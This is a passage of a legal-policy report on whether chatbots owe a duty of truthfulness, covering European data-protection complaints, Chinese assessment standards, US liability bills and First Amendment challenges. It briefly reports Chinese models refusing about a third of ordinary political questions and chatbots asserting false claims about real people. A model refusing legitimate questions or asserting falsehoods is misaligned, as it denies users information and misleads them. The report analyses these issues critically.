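In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) are more concerned about small falsehoods than the severe ones Evans and colleagues wanted to start with. They use "careless speech" to mean confident output that contains subtle errors, oversimplifications or biased selection of information. A single instance may not injure anyone, but they expect the accumulation to degrade and homogenise what a society knows.

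Wachter and colleagues found no general duty of truthfulness in European human rights law. Narrower duties apply to scientists, schools, archives and libraries, and sometimes to advertisers. They think that, among the free-expression duties, the rules for archives and libraries are the most promising to extend, since people increasingly use chatbots to look things up.

They found a closer precedent in a 2013 German case. The chairman of a food supplement company had sued Google because its autocomplete suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" after his name. Neither association had any basis in fact. The suggestions reflected what other people had typed, but the Federal Court of Justice held that users expect suggestions to have some real connection with the search. Google did not have to filter out errors in advance, but once someone notified it of an unlawful suggestion, it had to act and prevent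 similar ones.

Wachter and colleagues accept that the precedent is narrow. The chairman won because the suggestions damaged his reputation, and careless speech rarely harms a particular person's reputation. The case is therefore a better model for correcting false accusations than oversimplified accounts of events such as the French Revolution.

"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" proposes a legal duty on providers to minimise careless speech, mostly by changing how they build their systems. Providers would have to draw on diverse sources, report publicly on how they align models with the truth, and consult the people affected by contentious topics. According to the University of Oxford's summary (2024), they would also have to explain their fine-tuning and build fact checking and confidence scores into outputs. No single public or private body would decide what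 is true.

A regulator could check fairly easily whether a company had published a report or held a consultation, but judging whether its sources were "representative" is much harder. Wachter and colleagues object to models that turn truth into a matter of majority opinion, but requiring plurality could produce false balance unless someone weighs the sources by evidence. On vaccines and autism, a dozen studies from different countries provide useful diversity, while an anti-vaccine campaigner's website does not. The proposal also leaves the penalty for a breach largely open, although Wachter and colleagues think liability law offers the strongest route.

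### False statements about people in European law

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. The duty covers only information about identifiable living people, such as a date of birth, so it doesn't apply to a false claim about vaccines.

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems tested such a duty with his own date of birth, which ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Fortune (2024) reported that he asked OpenAI to stop the error and was told this was impossible. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, the company said it could block certain prompts but not correct the data. Blocking questions about a person also removes correct answers about them.

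A more serious complaint followed in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely told him he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and trying to murder a third. In the complaint, noyb (2025), the organisation that Schrems founded, argued that such output violates the accuracy principle. It wants OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. ChatGPT no longer repeats the story, a change that heise online, citing noyb, attributes to its newer ability to search the web. Search may have corrected what users see without removing the source of the error in the model.

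Neither complaint is known to have led to a ruling on accuracy. The Austrian regulator decided in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for Schrems's case, and by January 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission was handling it, according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. OpenAI has its European base in Ireland. The Norwegian case also went to the Irish regulator, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing.

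Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction, finding that the case should have gone to Ireland once OpenAI had an establishment there. The alleged breaches concerned matters such as the legal basis for training and the lack of age checks, and did not include a separate charge of inaccuracy. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the case produced the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period.

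Regulators have achieved more through pressure than through penalties. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI introduced a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training. These changes help people control their data, but they don't help anyone the chatbot has falsely accused.

### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The European Union's two best-known digital laws do not impose a general duty of truthfulness on chatbots. The AI Act's accuracy requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They do not cover a general chatbot unless someone uses it for such a purpose. The chatbot's provider must tell users that they are talking to a machine and mark synthetic output, but as Wachter and colleagues point out, a reader who knows that a machine wrote a sentence still doesn't know whether it is true.

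Developers of general-purpose models must also document them. Developers of the largest models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which regulators could interpret to include mass disinformation. That duty would be to manage the risk, so an isolated false answer about climate change would not breach it.

The Digital Services Act takes a similar approach. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to public health, elections and fundamental rights, and to submit to outside audits. Wachter and colleagues doubt that the Act covers a stand-alone chatbot, because its provider creates content instead of hosting other people's. The Act does cover a large search engine that builds a chatbot into its results. This distinction matters more now that many chatbots search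 the web, but companies have no general duty to give true answers whether or not the Act covers them.

New liability rules won't help much with careless speech either. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person could claim compensation if defective software injured them, but not if it taught them a distorted version of history. A companion directive on AI liability would have made some claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

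### Accuracy and state values in China

China imposes the most direct controls on what chatbots assert. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services with six other agencies in July 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that endangers national security or damages the country's image. It also requires effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable. An April 2023 draft had required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed.

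Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before release. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, turns the assessment into tests on banks of questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of replies acceptable |
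| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

A developer can't pass by having its model refuse every political question, because the model must give acceptable answers to the questions in the last bank, including those about China's political system, history and national heroes.

Accuracy has a small place in these tests. The list of risks includes spreading "false and harmful information", in the same category as inciting subversion. For sensitive services such as medical information, it also includes content that seriously conflicts with scientific common sense or mainstream understanding. None of the other rules comes closer to requiring AI systems to follow a scientific consensus. But the general question bank needs only 20 questions on that risk, or 1% of the minimum total. A random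 sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, and a model could get them all wrong and still pass because the pass mark allows 100 failures.

The two demands conflict when an accurate answer embarrasses the state. Historians estimate that the army killed hundreds of people, possibly many more, when it suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. A chatbot answer that included this estimate would be accurate, but an assessor could fail the chatbot for damaging the national image.

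Research on how Chinese models behave is consistent with this pressure. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, compared with less than 3% for models from OpenAI and Meta. Some replies were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Post-training may have taught the model to avoid him, or censors may have removed so much about him from the Chinese internet that the model guessed. The answer is inaccurate either way, but only the first explanation would make it a direct effect of the developer's compliance.

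In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models did. The US government is a rival of China's and chose which narratives to test, so the refusal rates are the stronger evidence. Newer models may behave differently.

### Liability for misleading replies

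A court can also judge a chatbot's answer after it has cost someone money. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger. The airline's website chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. To judge the reply, the tribunal only had to compare it with the airline's published policy.

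The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), known as S 5668, would stop companies that use a chatbot in place of a human representative from disclaiming liability for "materially misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information" that causes financial loss or other demonstrable harm. Telling customers that they are talking to a machine would not be a defence. A company could avoid liability by correcting the information and substantially repairing the harm within 30 days of notice, but a separate clause on bodily harm does not include this exception.

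The bill would also make the company that deploys a chatbot responsible for keeping the chatbot's answers in line with the company's own policies, product details and terms of service. A developer that only licenses the technology to that company would be exempt. An airline could therefore be liable for an error that it could not fix in the model, although it could restrict the chatbot to quoting approved text.

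*Same old playbook, new target*, an article from the US free-speech organisation FIRE, objects that this is in effect a "breathtakingly broad" misinformation bill, which would let the government punish speech it considers false, or true but harmful. FIRE argues that the First Amendment forbids such punishment. Its description of the bill is partly inaccurate, since the text contains no fines for misleading replies and requires age checks only for "companion" chatbots. But the bill's definition of a companion includes chatbots that simulate professional relationships or even relationships between strangers, so many ordinary chatbots might qualify.

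FIRE's main objection is a good one, because the bill lists "harmful" separately from "incorrect" and so could cover a true reply. For example, a parent might decide against a vaccine after a clinic's chatbot accurately describes its rare side effects. If the child then catches measles, the parent might argue that the information was harmful and led to bodily injury. A cautious clinic would therefore have its chatbot say less. Removing "harmful" would answer much of this objection, though a court would still have to decide when a true reply was misleading.

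The bill has not become law. It reached its third reading in the Senate in March 2025, but Plural Policy's *S 5668* shows that senators sent it to the Rules Committee that June, and BillTrack50's *NY S05668* lists it as in committee from 7 January 2026. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, explains that a related bill, S 7263, would let users sue over chatbots that give professional advice that only licensed people may give. Liability would instead depend on whether the chatbot had in effect practised medicine or law, and accurate advice would not necessarily be a defence.

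### Statements with a record and positions without one

| Design | What triggers the duty | Who judges | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | A statement that AI should have recognised as probably false | Certifiers and adjudicators | Penalties or loss of a certificate |
| Wachter and colleagues | Building a model without enough care for truth | Public institutions, with civil society | Largely unspecified |
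| GDPR accuracy principle | False data about a living person | Data-protection regulators and courts | Orders to correct or erase, and fines |
| Chinese measures and standard | Unacceptable, inaccurate or unreliable output | Assessors and the internet regulator | No registration, orders to correct, or suspension |
| New York S 5668 | A bad reply that causes demonstrable harm | Courts | Liability, usually avoidable by a prompt remedy |

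The GDPR complaints and the New York clause on company policies concern single statements that someone can check against a record. Holmen's case depends on whether a court convicted him, and the airline passenger's case on what the airline had published. China's tests also judge positions, including what a model may say about the political system. The adjudicator that Evans and colleagues propose would face both kinds of question, but where the facts are in dispute it would judge only how confident the answer is. Wachter and colleagues would regulate how companies build models, though the consultations they propose on contentious topics would inevitably deal with positions. New York's broader clause could require a court to rule on almost anything, including a disputed question in medicine.

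Judges can apply a rule about recorded facts more consistently because the answer depends little on who is judging. If two evaluators each independently classify statements correctly 98% of the time when a record exists, they will agree on 0.98² + 0.02², or about 96%, of them. If each is right only 60% of the time on disputed questions, they will agree on 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, which is barely better than tossing coins. For a question of value, there may be no correct classification. A company can't predict what evaluators will penalise on disputed questions or questions of value, so it has a reason to avoid those subjects.

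A government can make judgements about positions consistent by fixing the approved answers in advance. Every Chinese developer, for example, can learn which answers about Tiananmen Square will fail. But the judgements are consistent because they follow the official position, and they would be just as consistent if that position were false.

Records can also be wrong. If a clinic's published policy states that a supplement cures arthritis, its chatbot complies with New York's policy clause by repeating the claim. A customer who bought the supplement would have to rely on the bill's broader clause, and the court would need medical evidence. Judging that claim is still easier than ruling on whether a vaccine should be mandatory, because trials can test the supplement and both sides can question the experts.

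The simpler kind of rule can cover some disputed questions if the system attributes claims to their sources. Evans and colleagues suggest that a truthful system could report what surveys of economists have found about the minimum wage without taking a position on its effects. An adjudicator could check that report against the surveys, just as a court could check a chatbot's account of the CDC's autism page against the page itself. A developer could still mislead users with accurate reports by choosing which surveys the system mentions.

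## When a neutrality or disclosure rule becomes compelled speech

FIRE objects to New York's chatbot bill on First Amendment grounds, and developers could raise similar objections to many other US rules about what AI systems say. The First Amendment bars the government from restricting speech, and since 1943 the Supreme Court has read it as also limiting the government's power to compel speech. A court judging such a rule would ask whether a chatbot's output is speech, whether the rule compels it and how strict a test applies. It would also ask whether the government is acting as a regulator or in another role, such as buying software for its own offices.

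### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

No employee writes or approves the sentences that a chatbot produces, so a developer's claim to free speech depends on choices it made earlier. In their filing on the FTC's proposal, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue that developers' choices of training text, replies to reward and system prompt are expressive. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* reports that when xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, it cited the published system prompt for Grok 4.1, which tells the chatbot how to handle subjective political questions. Someone at xAI had to decide how it should handle them, much as a newspaper editor decides how reporters should cover an election.

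The groups rely heavily on Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a challenge to Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but a majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and ranks other people's posts.

Four of the nine justices questioned whether every automated choice counts as expression. Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, imagined a company that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool work out what that means. She wondered whether any person had then made an expressive choice. Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, pointed out that even the people who build such systems often can't explain the systems' decisions. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave.

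Barrett's example suggests that protection may depend on how closely an output follows a person's decision. If a developer adopts a policy that its chatbot should state plainly that people are causing global warming, and trains the model to follow it, the reply reflects an editorial judgement. If the chatbot invents the title of an article, nobody at the company chose or wanted that output.

Users also have rights. In Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the recipients, not those of the foreign publishers. By the same reasoning, someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines could object if the government dictated the reply, even though the chatbot has no rights.

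The law professor Peter Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a language model produces text, because the developer does not know what the model will output and the user is only asking for information. *Lamont* is a weaker precedent on this view, because people had written the propaganda in that case. The Court remarked in a 1976 case about advertising drug prices that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker".

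Courts might also treat some AI outputs as part of how a product works. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopaedia was not liable to two readers who relied on it, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and compared the charts to a compass. A chatbot's essay on a carbon tax resembles the encyclopaedia, while its calculation of a child's medicine dose from body weight is closer to the charts.

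One of the first judges to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech left the question open. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that his conversations with one of the chatbots had contributed to his death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained to her satisfaction why words strung together by a language model should count. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her order.

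In a later case, xAI argued that Minnesota had restricted speech by banning AI tools that make realistic fake nudes. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the district judge refused to block the law mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court temporarily blocked it in October 2026. The temporary block does not settle whether AI output is speech.

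Courts will probably protect the answers that truth and neutrality rules cover, because developers publish explicit policies for such answers and users have a strong interest in political and scientific information. Denying all protection would also let a state order every chatbot to repeat the CDC's page on autism, or to praise the governor, without violating the First Amendment.

### How a duty of neutrality compels speech

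The Supreme Court has built its rules on compelled speech from cases that have nothing to do with computers:

- **West Virginia v. Barnette (1943):** The state could not expel schoolchildren who refused to salute the flag.
- **Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974):** Florida could not make a newspaper print replies from political candidates it had criticised.
- **Wooley v. Maynard (1977):** New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his licence plate.
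- **Hurley (1995):** Massachusetts could not make the private organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade include a gay, lesbian and bisexual group marching under its own banner.
- **303 Creative v. Elenis (2023):** Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Both sides had agreed that the websites would be expressive, which a state is unlikely to concede about a chatbot.

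The Court has also allowed some compulsion. It let California require a shopping centre to admit people collecting signatures, and let Congress require cable companies to carry local television channels. In *The Law of Compelled Speech* (2018), the law professor Eugene Volokh explains the difference with the idea of a "coherent speech product". Adding something to such a product, like a newspaper or a parade, changes what its maker is saying. A shopping centre isn't a coherent speech product, because its owner doesn't normally choose visitors by their opinions.

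A chatbot answers in one voice, and its developer trains it to include some things and leave out others, so it looks more like a newspaper than a shopping centre. The comparison is less clear for a bare model that other companies rent and instruct, because those companies choose much of what it says. That makes the developer more like a cable operator.

A duty of neutrality can compel speech, even though it seems milder than a duty to take sides. Florida's law in Tornillo gave every candidate the same right of reply, but it still required newspapers to print the replies. If a law required chatbots to present both sides of politically disputed questions, officials might decide that the cause of global warming was one of them. A chatbot that now says humans are warming the planet, mainly by burning fossil fuels, could add an argument that the sun is responsible, which would be compelled speech.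 It could drop its conclusion, which would be a restriction on speech. Or it could refuse to discuss the subject. In Tornillo, the Court worried that editors who had to print replies might likewise avoid controversy because it was safer.

The three groups argue that even an evenly applied accuracy or neutrality standard is viewpoint discrimination, because it stops developers from building a system around a viewpoint. That stretches the term, since the standard would burden every viewpoint alike. The label may make little difference in court, though. Officials can't apply such a standard without examining what the chatbot said, which makes it content-based, and content-based rules usually face the strictest test.

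Compelling a true statement can also violate the First Amendment. North Carolina once required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in 1988, although many donors would have wanted the information, and suggested that the state could publish the figures itself. A law requiring every chatbot to insert a sentence about the scientific consensus would therefore need a strong justification, even if the sentence were correct.

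Broadcasting is the main exception. US regulators used to require radio and television stations to cover controversial issues fairly, and in 1969 the Supreme Court upheld rules of this kind because broadcast frequencies were scarce. Regulators stopped enforcing the general duty in 1987. A chatbot does not use a scarce frequency, although someone could argue that only a few companies can afford to train the best models. Florida lost in Tornillo after making a similar argument that a few owners had come to control the newspaper market.

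### Choosing the test

A finding that a law compels speech does not end the case, because the government may still be able to justify the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

| Test | Where it usually applies | What the law must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Rules about the content of speech | It serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws pass. |
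| Central Hudson | Commercial speech, such as advertising | It directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. Some laws pass. |
| Zauderer | Compelled disclosures in commerce | The disclosure is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass. |

The Zauderer standard takes its name from an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that the state could require him to say so, because the disclosure was factual and kept the advertisement from misleading people.

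NIFLA v. Becerra (2018) shows how narrow the standard can be. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about where women could get free or low-cost abortions. The notice was accurate, but the Court refused to apply Zauderer, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Centres without a medical licence had to display a notice saying so. This notice was closer to a plain statement of fact, but the Court found the requirement too burdensome. For example, a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word government statement around it, in as many as 13 languages.

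A fact can therefore fall outside Zauderer because people argue about its subject. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that lower courts have extended this reasoning beyond politics, for instance to some disputed health warnings. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested that the state could require companies to publish their existing moderation policies, but they applied strict scrutiny because this law also made companies take a position on subjects the state had chosen.

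### Publishing a prompt and declaring an ideology

The difference between an existing policy and a new statement on a contested subject also separates possible disclosures about AI:

| Required disclosure | What the company would publish | Likely difficulty in court |
|---|---|---|
| Training sources | A description of its data | Trade secrets, and how much detail is necessary |
| System prompt | Instructions it has already written | Security, trade secrets, and which version counts |
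| Test scores | Results on a named test | Whether the test measures what officials say it does |
| Assessment of bias | Its own judgement about a contested subject | The company may have to adopt the state's idea of bias |
| Priority of ideology over accuracy | A statement of belief that discredits its own product | Neither purely factual nor uncontroversial |

The three groups oppose the FTC's proposed disclosure but think a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts might be constitutional. Such a law would not require a developer to write anything new or take a side. If a prompt includes an instruction to follow CDC guidance on medical questions, the company would only have to publish that instruction. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts.

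Publishing a prompt may not show how a developer steers a model, because the developer can put the same aim into training and leave the prompt empty. A company that expects an attorney general to read its prompt might also delete a lawful but unpopular instruction. Volokh notes that courts are suspicious of forced disclosures that deter people from speaking, such as laws that made campaigners put their names on leaflets. A court would ask whether officials planned to inform users or to look for viewpoints they disliked.

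The FTC's proposal would let a company avoid a charge of deception by prominently disclosing that it puts ideology above accuracy. The groups call this a compelled profession of belief and compare it to a flag salute and a loyalty oath. They also cite a 2015 appeals court ruling against a federal rule on minerals from war zones, in which the court objected to making a company publicly condemn itself.

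The comparison fits a developer that doesn't accept the FTC's description of its aims. For example, a company might train its model to use transgender people's chosen names because it considers this accurate and polite. To avoid an FTC case, it might have to announce that it had sacrificed accuracy to ideology. The comparison fits less well if a company advertises a politically impartial chatbot and its records show that it rewarded replies favouring one party. Requiring that company to correct its advertisement would be close to what Ohio required of the lawyer. The FTC would still have to limit how prominent and persistent the correction must be, because the Court objected to that kind of burden in the billboard notice.

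### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

A court is already considering how much a state can make developers disclose. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering 12 topics. The topics include the data's sources or owners, its approximate size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers must also state whether they cleaned or modified the data and why. A developer that removed low-quality blogs to make its model more accurate on climate would presumably have to say so.

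xAI sued in the Central District of California in late December 2025, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains. The company claims that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. It also alleges viewpoint discrimination because the law exempts some security and military systems, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. This last claim looks weak. An exemption for aircraft or military software depends on what the system is for, not on any opinion its developer holds.

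Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his order, in which he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. xAI had argued that California really wanted to influence what the company's models say, but Bernal found nothing in the law to support this. He saw nothing political about a customer wanting to know whether a developer had trained a model on particular medical or scientific data.

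He was inclined to regard the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he didn't apply Zauderer because the Supreme Court has mostly used it to correct misleading advertising. Under the stricter Central Hudson test, he concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. More evidence could show that the summaries are of little use to customers, or that California asked for more than it needed.

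On appeal, California's attorney general calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). S.T.O.P., a privacy group that supports the law, compares them to an ingredient label and thinks they easily pass Zauderer. The Knight Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University, also wants a relaxed test for accurate information about commercial products. It argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that such laws can break companies' monopoly on information about how AI systems work. xAI asks for strict scrutiny and argues that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of its sources.

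The ingredient comparison is good but incomplete. A jam label doesn't reveal the recipe, and the quantities in jam matter less to a rival than the quantities in a language model's training data might. But a summary such as "public web pages and licensed books" gives away very little. The law's list of topics is open-ended, and at the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force in the meantime.

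Shortly before, on 9 November, the same appeals court allowed California to make companies report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A company can measure its own fuel use fairly directly, but estimating its financial risk from climate change takes many more assumptions. If the judges think about AI in the same way, a requirement to list data sources would be legally safer than a requirement to assess bias.

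Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad win for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could undermine existing and future transparency laws well beyond training data. The ruling could also be narrow, because the court is only deciding whether to suspend the law while the main case continues.

### Regulator, buyer, advertising enforcer and informal pressurer

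The government faces the strictest limits when it regulates what private companies offer the public. In Moody, the majority said it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. Good intentions would not make it constitutional for a law to tell every developer how to balance its answers on abortion or taxes.

The government can choose the words it pays for. An agency that commissions a leaflet may reject a draft that contradicts its policy, and it may also refuse a chatbot that argues with visitors to its website. The three groups accept that the 2025 order on "woke AI" may well be permissible for models the government buys, but they consider its list of disfavoured ideas blatantly discriminatory if officials apply it to the wider market.

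The First Amendment also limits how the government can use funding and contracts to influence speech. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require organisations that received money to fight HIV abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the condition controlled what they said outside the funded programme. In 1996 the Court held that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from retaliation for their speech, in a case about a Kansas county that ended its contract with a rubbish collector after he criticised its officials. An agency may therefore reject a model because its answers are unsuitable for the agency's work, but not because the developer's chief executive criticised the president.

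The FTC enforces advertising law, so it can punish false claims about a product. The three groups support cases like the one against DoNotPay over its chatbot lawyer, but they object that the new proposal reverses the usual remedy. A company that makes a false claim normally has to stop making it. Under the proposal, a company that has called its chatbot accurate would have to either build the chatbot to match the FTC's understanding of accuracy or publish a disclaimer.

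The groups ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency would announce that readers expect the truth, so a newspaper that puts an undisclosed ideology first must change its editing or print a prominent notice. Most American lawyers would expect a court to strike that down. The groups say they would object just as firmly if a future FTC used the same power over AI answers about climate science or vaccine safety.

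The newspaper comparison is persuasive against the FTC's broad theory that every developer has implicitly promised the best possible output, but it doesn't extend to specific lies. Press freedom would not excuse a newspaper for advertising "no paid articles" while selling its front page. The groups also call the proposal a prior restraint, a restriction that takes effect before anyone has spoken. That label is harder to defend, because developers need no permission to release a model and the FTC would still have to prove its case afterwards.

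Government pressure can be unconstitutional even without a binding rule. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission couldn't ban books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited to ask what they had done. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship. In 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, the Court unanimously confirmed that officials may criticise speech but may not threaten a company to make it suppress speech.

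Proving the threat is difficult. In another 2024 case, Murthy v. Missouri, people whose posts about COVID-19 and other subjects had disappeared from social media blamed pressure from federal officials. The Court dismissed the case because they had not shown that this pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause them future harm. A user whose chatbot became vaguer about vaccines would have the same problem. The developer might know which official had called, but it would also have the most to lose by suing.

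### Colorado's law and the claim to truth

Colorado's 2024 AI law gave xAI an opportunity to argue that the state had made truth-seeking illegal. The law, SB24-205, applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or health care. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", which included both deliberate unequal treatment and unlawful effects on protected groups. They also had to tell their customers, the public and the state attorney general about those risks. Each violation could cost $20,000.

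In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 April, xAI says that it designed Grok to answer to "only evidence and reason". It argues that Colorado's AI Act would force it to abandon that aim and promote the state's views on racial justice. The law's definition of discrimination excluded efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and xAI says this proves that the state favoured one side of a political argument. It relies on *Hurley* and *303 Creative*. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) lists three further claims: that the law was too vague, burdened commerce between states and denied equal protection.

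The claim about truth overstates what the law required. SB24-205 covered consequential decisions, so it did not regulate what Grok said to a student who asked whether employers discriminate by race. Its exclusion for diversity efforts permitted those efforts but did not require them. Courts have long allowed states to ban discriminatory decisions even when the ban affects words. In Rumsfeld v. FAIR (2006), the Supreme Court gave the example of an employer who has to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only".

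xAI would have a better case if the duty of care had in practice forced it to change a general model's answers. A company that sells the same model to banks and to the public may not be able to adjust its loan advice without affecting its other replies. xAI would have to prove this with evidence about training. Its objection to the disclosures also has some force, because it would have had to report on "algorithmic discrimination" as Colorado defined it. The Ninth Circuit objected to a similar feature in the social media law, although its rulings do not bind courts in Colorado.

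The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued instead that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, both by making companies prevent unintended racial and other disparities and by exempting discrimination meant to promote diversity. Its officials also said publicly that such laws force models to produce false results. But the department's legal claim was not based on the First Amendment, and a ruling on equal protection would not decide whether Grok's output is speech.

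Three days later the court put the dispute on hold with the agreement of both sides. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the attorney general from enforcing the law, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block it. xAI must file that request within 28 days of the state adopting final rules.

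Colorado then replaced the law with SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new law drops the impact assessments, the reports to the attorney general and the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). Companies will still have to tell people when an automated system has helped make an important decision about them. In some cases, people can correct wrong data or ask a human to reconsider the decision. EPIC, a privacy group, thinks the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

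The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the state had scheduled a hearing on its draft rules for 26 October and that enforcement was still on hold. No court appears to have ruled on xAI's First Amendment claim since then. A required notice that a bank used an automated system to assess a loan is much harder to challenge on First Amendment grounds than a duty to prevent discrimination, because the notice states a simple fact about the bank's own conduct.

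### Three rules before a court

Suppose Congress required every chatbot offered to the public to be politically neutral. If a court treats the replies as speech, the rule compels or restricts speech whenever officials find a reply one-sided. The government would be acting as a regulator, so the court would apply strict scrutiny. Tornillo and Moody leave the government little room to correct the balance of private speech, even if its aim is to stop a few companies from swaying elections. The law would also fail narrow tailoring, because the government could publish comparisons of chatbots, offer a neutral one of its own or enforce competition law without dictating any company's replies. The rule would survive only if the court refused to treat the replies as speech and rejected users' right to receive them.

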